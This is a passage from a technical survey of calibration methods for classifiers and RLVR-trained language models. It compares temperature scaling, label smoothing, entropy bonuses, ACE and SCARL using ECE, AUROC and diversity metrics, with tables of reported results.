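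Suppose flattening lowers the model's confidence in its top answer from 90% to 75%. If that answer is right 70% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 5. If it is right 90% of the time, the model was perfectly calibrated, and flattening opens a gap of 15 points. Answer entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56 nats in both cases.

The temperature that closes the gap between confidence and accuracy is the log-odds of the confidence divided by the log-odds of the accuracy. For a model that is 90% confident, the temperature is 2.6 if the model is right 70% of the time, 1 if it is right 90% of the time, and 0.75 if it is right 95% of the time, in which case it should be more confident. Calculating the temperature therefore requires questions with known answers. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017, uses a held-out set of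 them to fit one temperature for all inputs. An entropy coefficient in RLVR has no such link to accuracy, though a sweep over several coefficients may include a good one.

### Zero calibration error and chance-level discrimination

Even a correctly fitted temperature can leave a model underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others. Suppose a model is 90% confident in all its answers. It is always right on half the questions and right half the time on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 75%. The table shows the effect of a temperature of 2, along with a third model that gives the same answers but has different confidence on the two halves.

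| | Confidence, always-right half | Confidence, half-right half | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before flattening | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| After flattening | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| Model that can tell them apart | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.125 |

Flattening reduces ECE to zero and improves the Brier score. Someone estimating the number of errors in 1,000 answers would have arrived at 100 using the original confidences, but would now correctly estimate 250. A uniform change can therefore fix average calibration without identifying which answers are doubtful.

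But these confidences don't help someone with time to check 500 of the answers decide which ones to check. Choosing at random would find about 125 of the 250 errors, while choosing by the third model's confidences would find all of them. Flattening also hasn't reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the two halves. The gap was 10 points on the easy half and 40 on the hard half, and now it is 25 on each. ECE is zero only because all the answers fall in the same bin, where underconfidence on the easy half cancels overconfidence on the hard half.

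With two possible answers, using a single temperature for every question cannot change AUROC, because the confidences stay in the same order. With more answers, the order can shift a little. For example, at $T=2$, a top answer at 60% drops to 55% if the only other answer has 40%, but to 28% if ten other answers have 4% each. The shift depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability, which may or may not be related to its errors.

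### The confidence penalty and label smoothing

Image classifiers are a favourable test of flattening because a classifier outputs only one distribution over a fixed list of labels. It has no wording entropy, so any added entropy is over answers.

The classifier version of the entropy bonus is the confidence penalty, from Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. It subtracts a multiple of the output's entropy from the usual training loss:

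$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{correct label}) - \gamma H(p).$$

The first term is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data it would already lead to calibrated probabilities. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that overfitting and a poor match between model and data can still leave a classifier miscalibrated in practice. The penalty can offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

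Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes the training targets instead. With $K$ labels and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target is $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the correct label and $\alpha/K$ for every other label. For ten labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, these are 0.91 and 0.01. A classifier that fitted these targets perfectly would be underconfident, because it would report 0.64 for a label with a 70% chance of being right.

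Real classifiers are usually overconfident, and label smoothing then improves their calibration. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on two image datasets and on English-to-German translation. For translation, they measured the calibration of each next-token prediction given the correct preceding tokens.

| Task | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, temperature scaling |
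|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet images | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Smoothing removed between half and five-sixths of the error, and a single fitted temperature did slightly better each time. But in translation, smoothing made the logarithmic score worse even though it improved ECE, and no temperature made up the difference. Unlike ECE, the logarithmic score also depends on how well the probabilities separate likely tokens from unlikely ones, so smoothing may have reduced that separation.

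Müller and colleagues found another sign of lost information when they used one network's outputs to train a smaller one. On handwritten digits, a teacher network trained with ordinary labels had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. Training the teacher with smoothing lowered its error rate to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. Their explanation is that smoothing pushes the teacher to treat all wrong labels as equally wrong, which erases information about how much an image resembles each of the other classes.

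### What happened to discrimination

*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) measured AUROC alongside ECE for both methods. The paper uses "refinement" to mean discrimination. The table shows five of its comparisons, all on labelled photographs.

| Dataset and network | ECE, ordinary | ECE, smoothing | ECE, penalty | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, smoothing | AUROC, penalty |
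|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.909 | 0.760 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.921 | 0.736 | 0.928 |
| STL-10, VGG-16 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.087 | 0.872 | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.870 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.020 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.864 |

Smoothing lowered AUROC in all five comparisons, and on CIFAR-10 the loss was large. The DenseNet result is the strongest evidence against smoothing, because ECE hardly moved while AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.74. The evidence against the confidence penalty is much weaker, because the penalty lowered ECE every time and its effect on AUROC was mostly small and once positive. Singh and colleagues suggest that their penalty may have been weak.

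On ImageNet, smoothing raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.059 for the network that Singh and colleagues used, but lowered it from 0.071 to 0.035 for a different network tested by Müller and colleagues. The results may differ because Singh and colleagues' network had less overconfidence for smoothing to remove. It started with about half the ECE and had overfitted little, with a training accuracy of about 77%, compared with more than 99% on the CIFAR datasets.

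Singh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the trade-off. They correctly note that if a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, so any method that lowers average confidence will lower ECE until the overconfidence is gone. They then derive an equation in which a higher AUROC also lowers ECE, but it fails on the 90%-confident model described above. That model is overconfident in its only occupied bin, as the derivation requires, yet the equation gives an ECE of 0.40 instead of the correct 0.15. The derivation wrongly equates the classifier's accuracy with the average accuracy of sorting its answers into right and wrong at different confidence thresholds.

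### Label smoothing as an untuned temperature

Minderer and colleagues tested whether label smoothing improves calibration in a way that temperature scaling can't. They trained EfficientNet-B4 image classifiers on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing, then tested them on images with blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Before temperature scaling, classifiers trained with smoothing were the best calibrated, and the best amount of smoothing depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling on clean images, the classifier trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. They conclude that smoothing "simply biases the model confidence", as temperature scaling does, but without being fitted to data.

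EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a related family of classifiers, was the only one in the main comparison trained with smoothing, and its members were underconfident on clean images. Their calibration could improve as the corruption got worse, because corrupted images tend to make classifiers overconfident, which cancelled the existing underconfidence. Testing only on corrupted images would have made these classifiers look better calibrated than they generally are.

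### Why smoothing can damage the ranking

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) explains why real classifiers trained with label smoothing don't keep their confidences in the right order. A classifier that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would keep the right order, because smoothing lowers every target by the same rule.

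Their explanation depends on how training changes the highest logit, which belongs to the label the classifier currently predicts. Each update lowers this logit in proportion to the predicted probability minus the target. If the prediction is right, smoothing reduces the target from 1 to $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$, which adds a downward push of $\alpha(1-1/K)$, or 0.09 with ten labels and $\alpha=0.1$. If the prediction is wrong, smoothing raises the target from 0 to $\alpha/K$, which adds an upward push of $\alpha/K$, or 0.01 with the same settings. So smoothing lowers confidence most where the classifier is likely to be right, which brings the confidence of right and wrong predictions closer together or even reverses their order.

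Xia and colleagues measured how smoothing affects selective classification, in which a program accepts confident predictions and rejects the rest, for example by passing them to a person. For two kinds of network on ImageNet and one on street scenes, smoothing made the accepted predictions less reliable once the program rejected a substantial share, and more smoothing reduced reliability further. When they allowed an error rate of only 1% among accepted ImageNet predictions, every classifier trained with smoothing had to reject nearly everything. In one street scene, a classifier trained normally and one trained with smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road. The first was much less certain there, while the second was extremely confident.

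The damage is largely reversible. Xia and colleagues recovered the lost performance by rescaling each input's logits after training so that uncertainty rises more when the highest logit is larger. The logits must therefore still have contained information about which predictions were doubtful, even though the confidences no longer reflected it.

### Smoothing in language models

Label smoothing has also improved calibration in language models. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned several open models to follow instructions and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ordinary instruction tuning made the models overconfident. Adding smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

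The benefit of smoothing was clear for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and much smaller for versions with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues argue that a model with a small internal representation and a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. It also uses smoothing as a remedy.

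These results are good evidence that uniformly pushing a language model towards higher entropy can reduce its overconfidence when the answer is a single option letter. But a lower calibration error doesn't rule out the problem Xia and colleagues found in image classifiers, where confidence became worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

### A different target for each input

Because some answers deserve more doubt than others, one alternative to flattening every prediction is to flatten only some of them. In *Selective Learning*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) criticise the confidence penalty, label smoothing and similar methods for applying the same pressure to every example, which can leave a classifier underconfident on easy examples and overconfident on hard ones. Their method treats the training set as a mixture of examples the model can learn and examples it can't, and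 raises entropy only on the second group. They report better calibration than with uniform methods, but the engineer has to choose what share of the examples to assume are hard.

Another approach is to give each input its own entropy target. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* with CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. They studied test-time adaptation, which adjusts such a model to new kinds of images without using labels. Adaptation usually improves accuracy, but it also makes the model more confident. On ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, four adaptation methods left the predicted label unchanged for 61% to 90% of the images. Accuracy on those images therefore stayed the same, but confidence rose by 9 to 30 points and ECE by 9 to 20.

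Their correction compares the entropy of each prediction before and after adaptation. If entropy fell, the program finds the smallest temperature that brings it back to its earlier value. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction alone. The predicted label never changes, so the accuracy gains from adaptation remain. The table gives average ECE on four variants of ImageNet, which was 0.050 before adaptation.

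| Adaptation method | After adaptation | With one global temperature | With each image's earlier entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 0.121 | 0.067 | 0.056 |
| TPS | 0.285 | 0.141 | 0.082 |
| TDA | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| DPE | 0.224 | 0.108 | 0.067 |
| DLAE | 0.215 | 0.103 | 0.067 |

Restoring each image's entropy also gave a lower average ECE than the global temperature on a second group of eleven datasets, though not on every dataset. Part of the advantage may come from the comparison's setup, because the global temperature came from the source data rather than from each test set. A temperature taken from other data can make calibration much worse. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, the global temperature raised TDA's ECE after adaptation from 0.015 to 0.110, while restoring each image's entropy raised it only to 0.045.

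For example, a model might classify two images, each with two possible labels. Before adaptation, it is 60% confident about the first image and 90% confident about the second. After adaptation, it is 95% confident about both, so any single temperature will give them equal confidence. Using each image's original entropy as its target gives a temperature of 7.3 for the first and 1.3 for the second, which brings the confidences back to 60% and 90%. This correction can separate the images because it uses the original model's predictions, which still differ between them.

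A further test supports this reading. Averaged over five ImageNet datasets, restoring the earlier entropy only for predictions where it had fallen reduced TPT's ECE from 0.116 to 0.052. Restoring it for every prediction gave 0.053, while restoring it only where it had risen gave 0.118. Jiang, Sun and colleagues also found that larger falls in entropy went with larger rises in ECE. In these tests, a fall from an input's earlier entropy was therefore a useful warning of overconfidence, even without labels. They didn't report AUROC for these comparisons, so we can't tell how much better the restored confidences rank right answers above wrong ones.

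The method depends on the original model being fairly well calibrated. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the original model was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.051. One adaptation method, DPE, raised its confidence and cut ECE to 0.017. Restoring the original entropy removed this justified confidence and increased ECE to 0.054.

Some RLVR controllers also target a model's entropy from before training, but they restore only an average. Suppose a model initially splits its probability evenly between two answers to one question and puts all of it on the right answer to another. Its answer entropies are 0.69 and 0 nats, which average 0.35. If training reduces both to 0, a controller can restore the average by adding 0.69 nats to the first question, 0.35 to each, or 0.69 to the second, which the model already answered correctly.

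## What happens to overconfidence in RLVR experiments when entropy is restored?

RLVR models usually look less overconfident when training keeps entropy high. But the main experiment behind this claim measures confidence by the probability of the tokens the model writes, which falls almost automatically when entropy rises. There is better evidence that confidence can become more informative while entropy stays high, but it comes from a method that also uses correctness to decide how strongly to reinforce each response.

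### Four entropy coefficients

The strongest evidence for a link between entropy and overconfidence comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Renren Jin and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics questions, setting the entropy bonus coefficient to −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. Entropy collapsed at 0 and collapsed further at −0.001, which rewards low entropy. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training.

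Jin and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in each response, then compared right responses with wrong ones. Before training, the right ones generally had higher averages. Plain GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. The negative coefficient made both changes larger, and the positive coefficients made them smaller. Overconfidence was therefore worst at −0.001, followed by 0, 0.001 and 0.002, the same order as how severely entropy collapsed. Because the runs differ only in the coefficient, the entropy bonus very likely caused the differences between them.

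### Average log-probability and entropy

Average log-probability is nearly the same quantity as policy entropy with the sign reversed. Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi(v \mid s_t)$ over the tokens a model might write, and sampling picks tokens with exactly those probabilities. For sampled responses of equal length,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = -\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

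A policy entropy of 0.25 nats therefore means an average log-probability of −0.25. In real runs the match is looser, because response lengths vary and the logged entropy may come from different questions. Still, a bonus that raises entropy will lower this kind of confidence whatever happens to the answers. By this measure, the model whose entropy exploded and which wrote meaningless text would be the least overconfident. The matching order of the four runs is what we would expect from the definitions, so it adds little evidence about calibration.

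The narrowing gap between right and wrong responses is more informative, but it could simply result from log-probabilities moving closer to zero. They can't rise above zero, so the gap has to shrink as both averages approach it. Suppose right responses average −0.20 and wrong ones −0.30, and training reduces every value to a tenth of its size. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.01, but the ranking of responses stays the same, and so does AUROC. Jin and colleagues plot the distributions for the Qwen runs but don't give an AUROC, so GRPO may have made confidence a less reliable way to rank responses, or it may only have compressed the scale.

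They also describe a well-calibrated model as one that gives right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones, but that property is discrimination. Testing calibration would mean comparing confidence with accuracy. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20% before training to about 44% with plain GRPO, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

The paper's 0.88 correlation between entropy and the variety of word sequences doesn't show that the entropy bonus changed any answers, because the variety measure counts paraphrases as new. A bonus that changed only the wording could have produced the same correlation and the same confidence ranking.

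Jin and colleagues also checked whether entropy predicts which questions a model gets wrong. They measured entropy over the text of the question and compared it with the share of 64 responses that were right. The average rank correlation over three benchmarks was 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both correlations are weak, and entropy was slightly higher on questions the model answered better, which is the opposite of what a measure of doubt should show. Yu, Li and Wu found that wrong responses have higher token entropy than right ones, but the two results are compatible because Yu, Li and Wu measured entropy over the response, not the question.

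The Llama model also became more confident under GRPO, with a smaller gap in confidence between right and wrong responses. One variant trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, which should make the model's own responses less likely. On the Qwen model, this variant ended with a policy entropy of 0.88, the highest in the paper's main comparison. On Llama, however, it raised the average probabilities of both right and wrong responses.

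### The token that states the answer

Where entropy is added in a response affects whether it corrects overconfidence. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied the token that states the final decision, such as an option letter or the word "Unsafe", and took its probability as the model's confidence. They tested three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and content moderation.

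One experiment sampled 64 responses to each question. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave its decision token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. Another experiment replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

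Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the decision token only extracts the decision already reached in the reasoning and carries no information about the model's uncertainty. Both experiments appear to have used the models before RLVR, but GRPO left the distribution of confidence almost unchanged, so the conclusion probably holds after RLVR too. They argue that RLVR can't fix this because the model produces almost no responses with moderate confidence for training to reinforce. Even if the model did produce such responses, a reward that depends only on the decision wouldn't favour them.

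Yaldiz and colleagues did not try an entropy bonus, but their diagnosis suggests that one would give training little reason to change the decision token in particular. It is a single token in a long response, so even a large change in its entropy barely affects the average entropy that the bonus rewards.

Flattening the distribution would also add as much doubt after sound reasoning as after faulty reasoning, just as a uniform temperature does. Some sampled responses would then contradict their own reasoning. This would usually lower accuracy, so the reward for correctness would push against the change.

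Entropy added earlier in a response can change the model's conclusion without lowering the probability of the decision token. A model might reason its way to "Safe" in half its responses and "Unsafe" in the other half, yet give its decision a probability near 1 every time. Its confidence would be 50% if measured by agreement among samples, but near 100% if measured by the decision token's probability. Whether restored entropy appears to reduce overconfidence therefore depends on how a study measures confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues address this problem by training the decision token directly.

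### ACE

One way to reduce overconfidence is to act on the wrong responses. GRPO gives every wrong response to a question the same negative advantage, however likely the model was to write it. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, instead penalise a wrong response more if training has made it more likely. Their method, ACE (asymmetric confidence-aware error penalty), compares the current policy with the reference model from before training:

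$$c = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

At the default strength, ACE multiplies the negative advantage by $1 + \ln(1+e^{c})$. The multiplier is 3.1 at $c=2$, 1.7 at $c=0$ and 1.05 at $c=-3$. Correct responses keep their usual advantage.

Xu, Sang and colleagues checked two Qwen models every 25 training steps for wrong responses that had become more likely than under the reference model. At every checkpoint, these made up a smaller share of wrong responses with ACE than with plain GRPO, and their average increase in likelihood was smaller. Entropy also fell more slowly with ACE. Both differences were in the hoped-for direction, but the paper shows their sizes only in plots. The entropy plot covers just the first 20 steps and ends before the first check on errors during training, so it can't show whether overconfidence and entropy kept moving together.

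"Overconfident" here describes a response that is more likely than it was before training, which is different from a model being more confident than its accuracy warrants. The average log-ratio over all of a model's own responses is its KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative. Some increase is therefore a normal result of training, and a method could make the increase smaller simply by changing the model less.

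ACE may also be less selective than it appears. Because $c$ is a per-token average, even a value of 0.1 means that a 1,000-token response has become $e^{100}$ times as likely as before, yet it raises the multiplier only from 1.69 to 1.74. ACE may therefore simply penalize most wrong responses about 1.7 times as much as usual. Giving negative advantages more weight can raise entropy by itself, as happened in the Qwen variant trained without positive advantages.

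A version of ACE without this uniform increase leaves the penalty unchanged when $c$ is zero or negative. It solved 93.1% of MATH500 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 91.3% for GRPO and 94.3% for full ACE, so the selective part seems to help the model find more solutions. Xu, Sang and colleagues don't report how this version affected entropy or confident errors.

### SCARL

*SCARL* (sequence confidence-aligned reinforcement learning) reports both entropy and how well confidence separates right from wrong responses. The method sums each response's token log-probabilities and converts the sums into shares of confidence among the responses to the same question. It then strengthens the update for right responses with a low share and wrong responses with a high share.

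For example, suppose two right responses have shares of 0.4 and 0.2, and two wrong ones 0.3 and 0.1. *SCARL* multiplies the advantages of the right responses by 0.86 and 1.14, and those of the wrong responses by 1.5 and 0.5. The more confident error gets three times the correction of the less confident one, while the average multiplier within each pair is 1.

The paper measures separation by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average confidence of right and wrong responses to the same question, divided by the typical spread within each group. Unlike the raw difference, d doesn't shrink merely because all the log-probabilities do. If confidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the paper's values of d over the last ten training steps and the AUROC estimated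 from this formula.

| Model and base algorithm | d without SCARL | d with SCARL | Estimated AUROC without | Estimated AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 0.65 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSPO | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Pretrain, GRPO | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In the Qwen3 run with DAPO, SCARL had doubled policy entropy by the end of training, from 0.50 to 1.02, and the model's confidence was a better guide to which responses were right.

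In that run, however, entropy was higher with SCARL than with plain DAPO from step 12 onward, but separation was lower for about the first 35 steps. So for more than 20 steps, the model with higher entropy had less informative confidence. *SCARL* attributes this to plain DAPO more strongly reinforcing correct responses that the model is already confident in.

The final improvement also results partly from the method's design. SCARL pushes responses with the same outcome towards equal confidence, which reduces the spread within each group and so raises d. Because SCARL uses correctness to set the size of each update, the result doesn't show that raising entropy alone would help.

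An ablation of SCARL adjusted updates by confidence in the same way for right and wrong responses, without using the outcome to set the target. Averaged over five benchmarks, it solved 56.6% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.4% for the base algorithm and 57.1% for full SCARL. The benefit therefore seems to depend on using correctness, but the differences are small, and the ablation measured problems solved rather than how well confidence separates right responses from wrong ones.

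### Rising accuracy and changing length

Even a direct measurement of ECE can mislead during RLVR, because accuracy usually rises. If a model is overconfident in every bin, adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. The results from Yaldiz and colleagues for Qwen3-4B illustrate this. The first two datasets contain multiple-choice questions, and the last two cover content moderation.

| Dataset | Accuracy, before and after GRPO | ECE, before and after GRPO | Accuracy plus ECE, before and after GRPO |
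|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0% → 81.8% | 21.0% → 17.0% | 97.9% → 98.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.4% → 92.8% | 10.7% → 6.7% | 99.1% → 99.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.1% → 89.0% | 24.3% → 11.0% | 98.4% → 100.0% |
| XSTest | 80.9% → 87.8% | 18.2% → 12.2% | 99.1% → 100.0% |

ECE fell on every dataset even though the model became slightly more confident. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose by an average of 5.9 points and ECE fell by 5.0. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better accuracy. An entropy intervention that helps a model learn more can also lower ECE by raising accuracy, without making the model better at expressing doubt.

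*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also warns that ECE may fall simply because accuracy improves. It therefore adds a measure called positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This keeps underconfident bins from obscuring the result, but accuracy still affects it. If confidence stays at 99% while accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, both measures fall from 0.39 to 0.19. Differences in accuracy between datasets have the same effect. Damani and colleagues report that an overconfident model seemed well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because its accuracy there was high.

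Accuracy can also fall when entropy rises. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, had a rank correlation of −0.89 with policy entropy during training. After training only on mathematics, plain GRPO scored 12.4% and the run with Clip-Higher scored 5.9%. Clip-Higher would have to lower confidence by 6.5 points to keep the gap between confidence and accuracy from growing.

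AUROC is a useful check because it doesn't automatically improve when accuracy rises. Yu, Niu and colleagues tracked it while training a Llama model with plain RLVR, measuring confidence by agreement among samples. Accuracy rose from 19% to 31%, and AUROC reached 0.81. Confidence can therefore be quite informative without an entropy intervention, so a study of one would need to compare its AUROC with that of a plain run.

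Response length can affect both token-based measures of confidence. *SCARL* sums log-probabilities, so longer responses look less confident. If correct responses have 500 tokens, wrong ones have 1,000, and every token has a log-probability of −0.25, the totals are −125 and −250. Length alone would then separate them perfectly. The paper treats length as a legitimate part of the signal, and replacing the sum with an average per token made SCARL worse than its base algorithm. But with a sum, d can rise because wrong responses become longer.

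Averaging per token, as Jin and colleagues do, avoids that problem, but it can make a wrong response look very confident if the response repeats itself until it reaches the length limit, because repeated text is easy to predict.

The best test would compare models with similar accuracy but very different entropy. Jin and colleagues have already trained such models. The table shows each run's final policy entropy and average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks. The runs differ only in how they control entropy.

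| Method | Final policy entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.3657 | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% |

Entropy differs by a factor of 30 across these runs, while accuracy stays within 2.3 points. The comparison is inexact because the entropies come from the last training step and the accuracies from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025. The paper doesn't report ECE or AUROC for any of the runs. A brief search for either measure under Clip-Higher, KL-Cov or an entropy bonus in RLVR also found nothing, though it could easily have missed a result. Comparing calibration across the runs might not require new training, because Jin and colleagues sampled and graded 64 responses to every test question, which is enough to measure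 agreement among the answers and compare it with accuracy.

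## When do diversity scores and calibration scores move in opposite directions?

Diversity scores measure how much a model's responses differ from each other, while calibration scores measure how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. The two can move in opposite directions because responses can become more or less varied without confidence getting any closer to accuracy. They can also improve together, so we can't infer from a rise in diversity whether calibration has improved or worsened.

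### What diversity scores reward

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses, divided by the total number of such sequences. Suppose a model answers a question twice, with "The answer is 42" and "The answer is 41". These responses contain six two-word sequences, of which four are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. If the responses are instead "The answer is 42" and "We therefore get 42", all six are different and distinct-2 rises to 1, even though the responses now agree on the answer.

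Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a measure of how many phrases a machine translation shares with human translations, to compare each response with the others. It is 1 if all the responses are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common, so a low score means high diversity. Nonsense can also get a low score. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) notes that responses sampled at high temperatures often contain tokens that don't belong to any natural language, and such tokens are unlikely to match anything in the other responses.

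A diversity score that counts distinct meanings, as semantic entropy does, is unaffected by paraphrases but rises when a model's answers disagree, even if none of them is right. A model that alternates between a right answer and a wrong one scores higher than one that is always right.

Pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, does check correctness. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a question are right, the estimate for that question is

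$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of ten responses are correct, pass@5 is 0.78. Pass@k requires only one success among k responses. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that it therefore ignores both the variety of correct solutions and how the model spreads its probability over responses.

Random guessing scores well on pass@k when $k$ is large. A model that picks AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possibilities is right 0.1% of the time, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes pass@k misleading for tasks with a limited set of answers. Models trained with RLVR usually beat their base models at small $k$ and lose to them at very large $k$, which other researchers have read as evidence that the base models can solve more problems. Dragoi and colleagues instead propose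 Cover@τ, which counts the problems that a model solves in at least a share τ of its attempts, so guessing scores poorly as τ rises.

None of these scores, including Cover@τ, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy.

### Three invented cases

A model could always write the same response to a given question, end it with "60% sure", and be right on 60% of questions. Its self-BLEU would be 1, all its samples for a question would have the same meaning, and its pass@k would be 60% for any $k$. The model would have no diversity, but its stated confidence would have an ECE of zero. Measuring its confidence by agreement among samples would instead give 100% confidence and an ECE of 0.4.

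Diversity can also rise while calibration gets worse. Suppose a model always answers a set of questions correctly, with a stated confidence of 100%. After a change in training, it spreads its samples evenly over five wrong answers to each question, and its stated confidence stays at 100%. The number of distinct answers per question rises from one to five, and ECE for the stated confidence rises from 0 to 1. Confidence measured by agreement among samples also becomes miscalibrated, though much less so, because it is 20% for each answer when none is right.

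In that example, pass@k would fall to zero and reveal the problem. But if one of ten samples were still right, pass@10 would stay at 100% while accuracy fell from 100% to 10%.

Both scores can also improve together. Suppose a model always answers A to questions on which A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. If it starts giving A in 60% of its samples and B in 40%, its answers become more varied. Its confidence in A, measured by agreement among samples, falls from 100% to 60%, so ECE falls from 0.4 to 0. As with Thompson sampling, accuracy also drops, in this case from 60% to 52%.

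A model can partly avoid this trade-off by listing several answers in one response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained models to do this and found better coverage and diversity on medical and other question sets. Its results suggest that this needn't harm calibration, though models trained to give a single answer were still more accurate on their top answer.

### Diversity and calibration after instruction tuning

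Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared diversity with calibration directly. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model chose an option and wrote five explanations. Proskurina and colleagues measured the diversity of the explanations and calculated ECE twice, once using the probability of the chosen option and once using verbalised confidence.

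| Model and questions | 1 − Self-BLEU, base → tuned | ECE from option probability, base → tuned | ECE from verbalised confidence, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.695 → 0.598 | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.671 → 0.628 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.734 → 0.654 | 0.016 → 0.127 | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.813 → 0.626 | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.108 → 0.119 |
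| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.803 → 0.626 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.833 → 0.745 | 0.051 → 0.152 | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.783 → 0.720 | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.795 → 0.719 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.814 → 0.773 | 0.077 → 0.115 | 0.240 → 0.159 |

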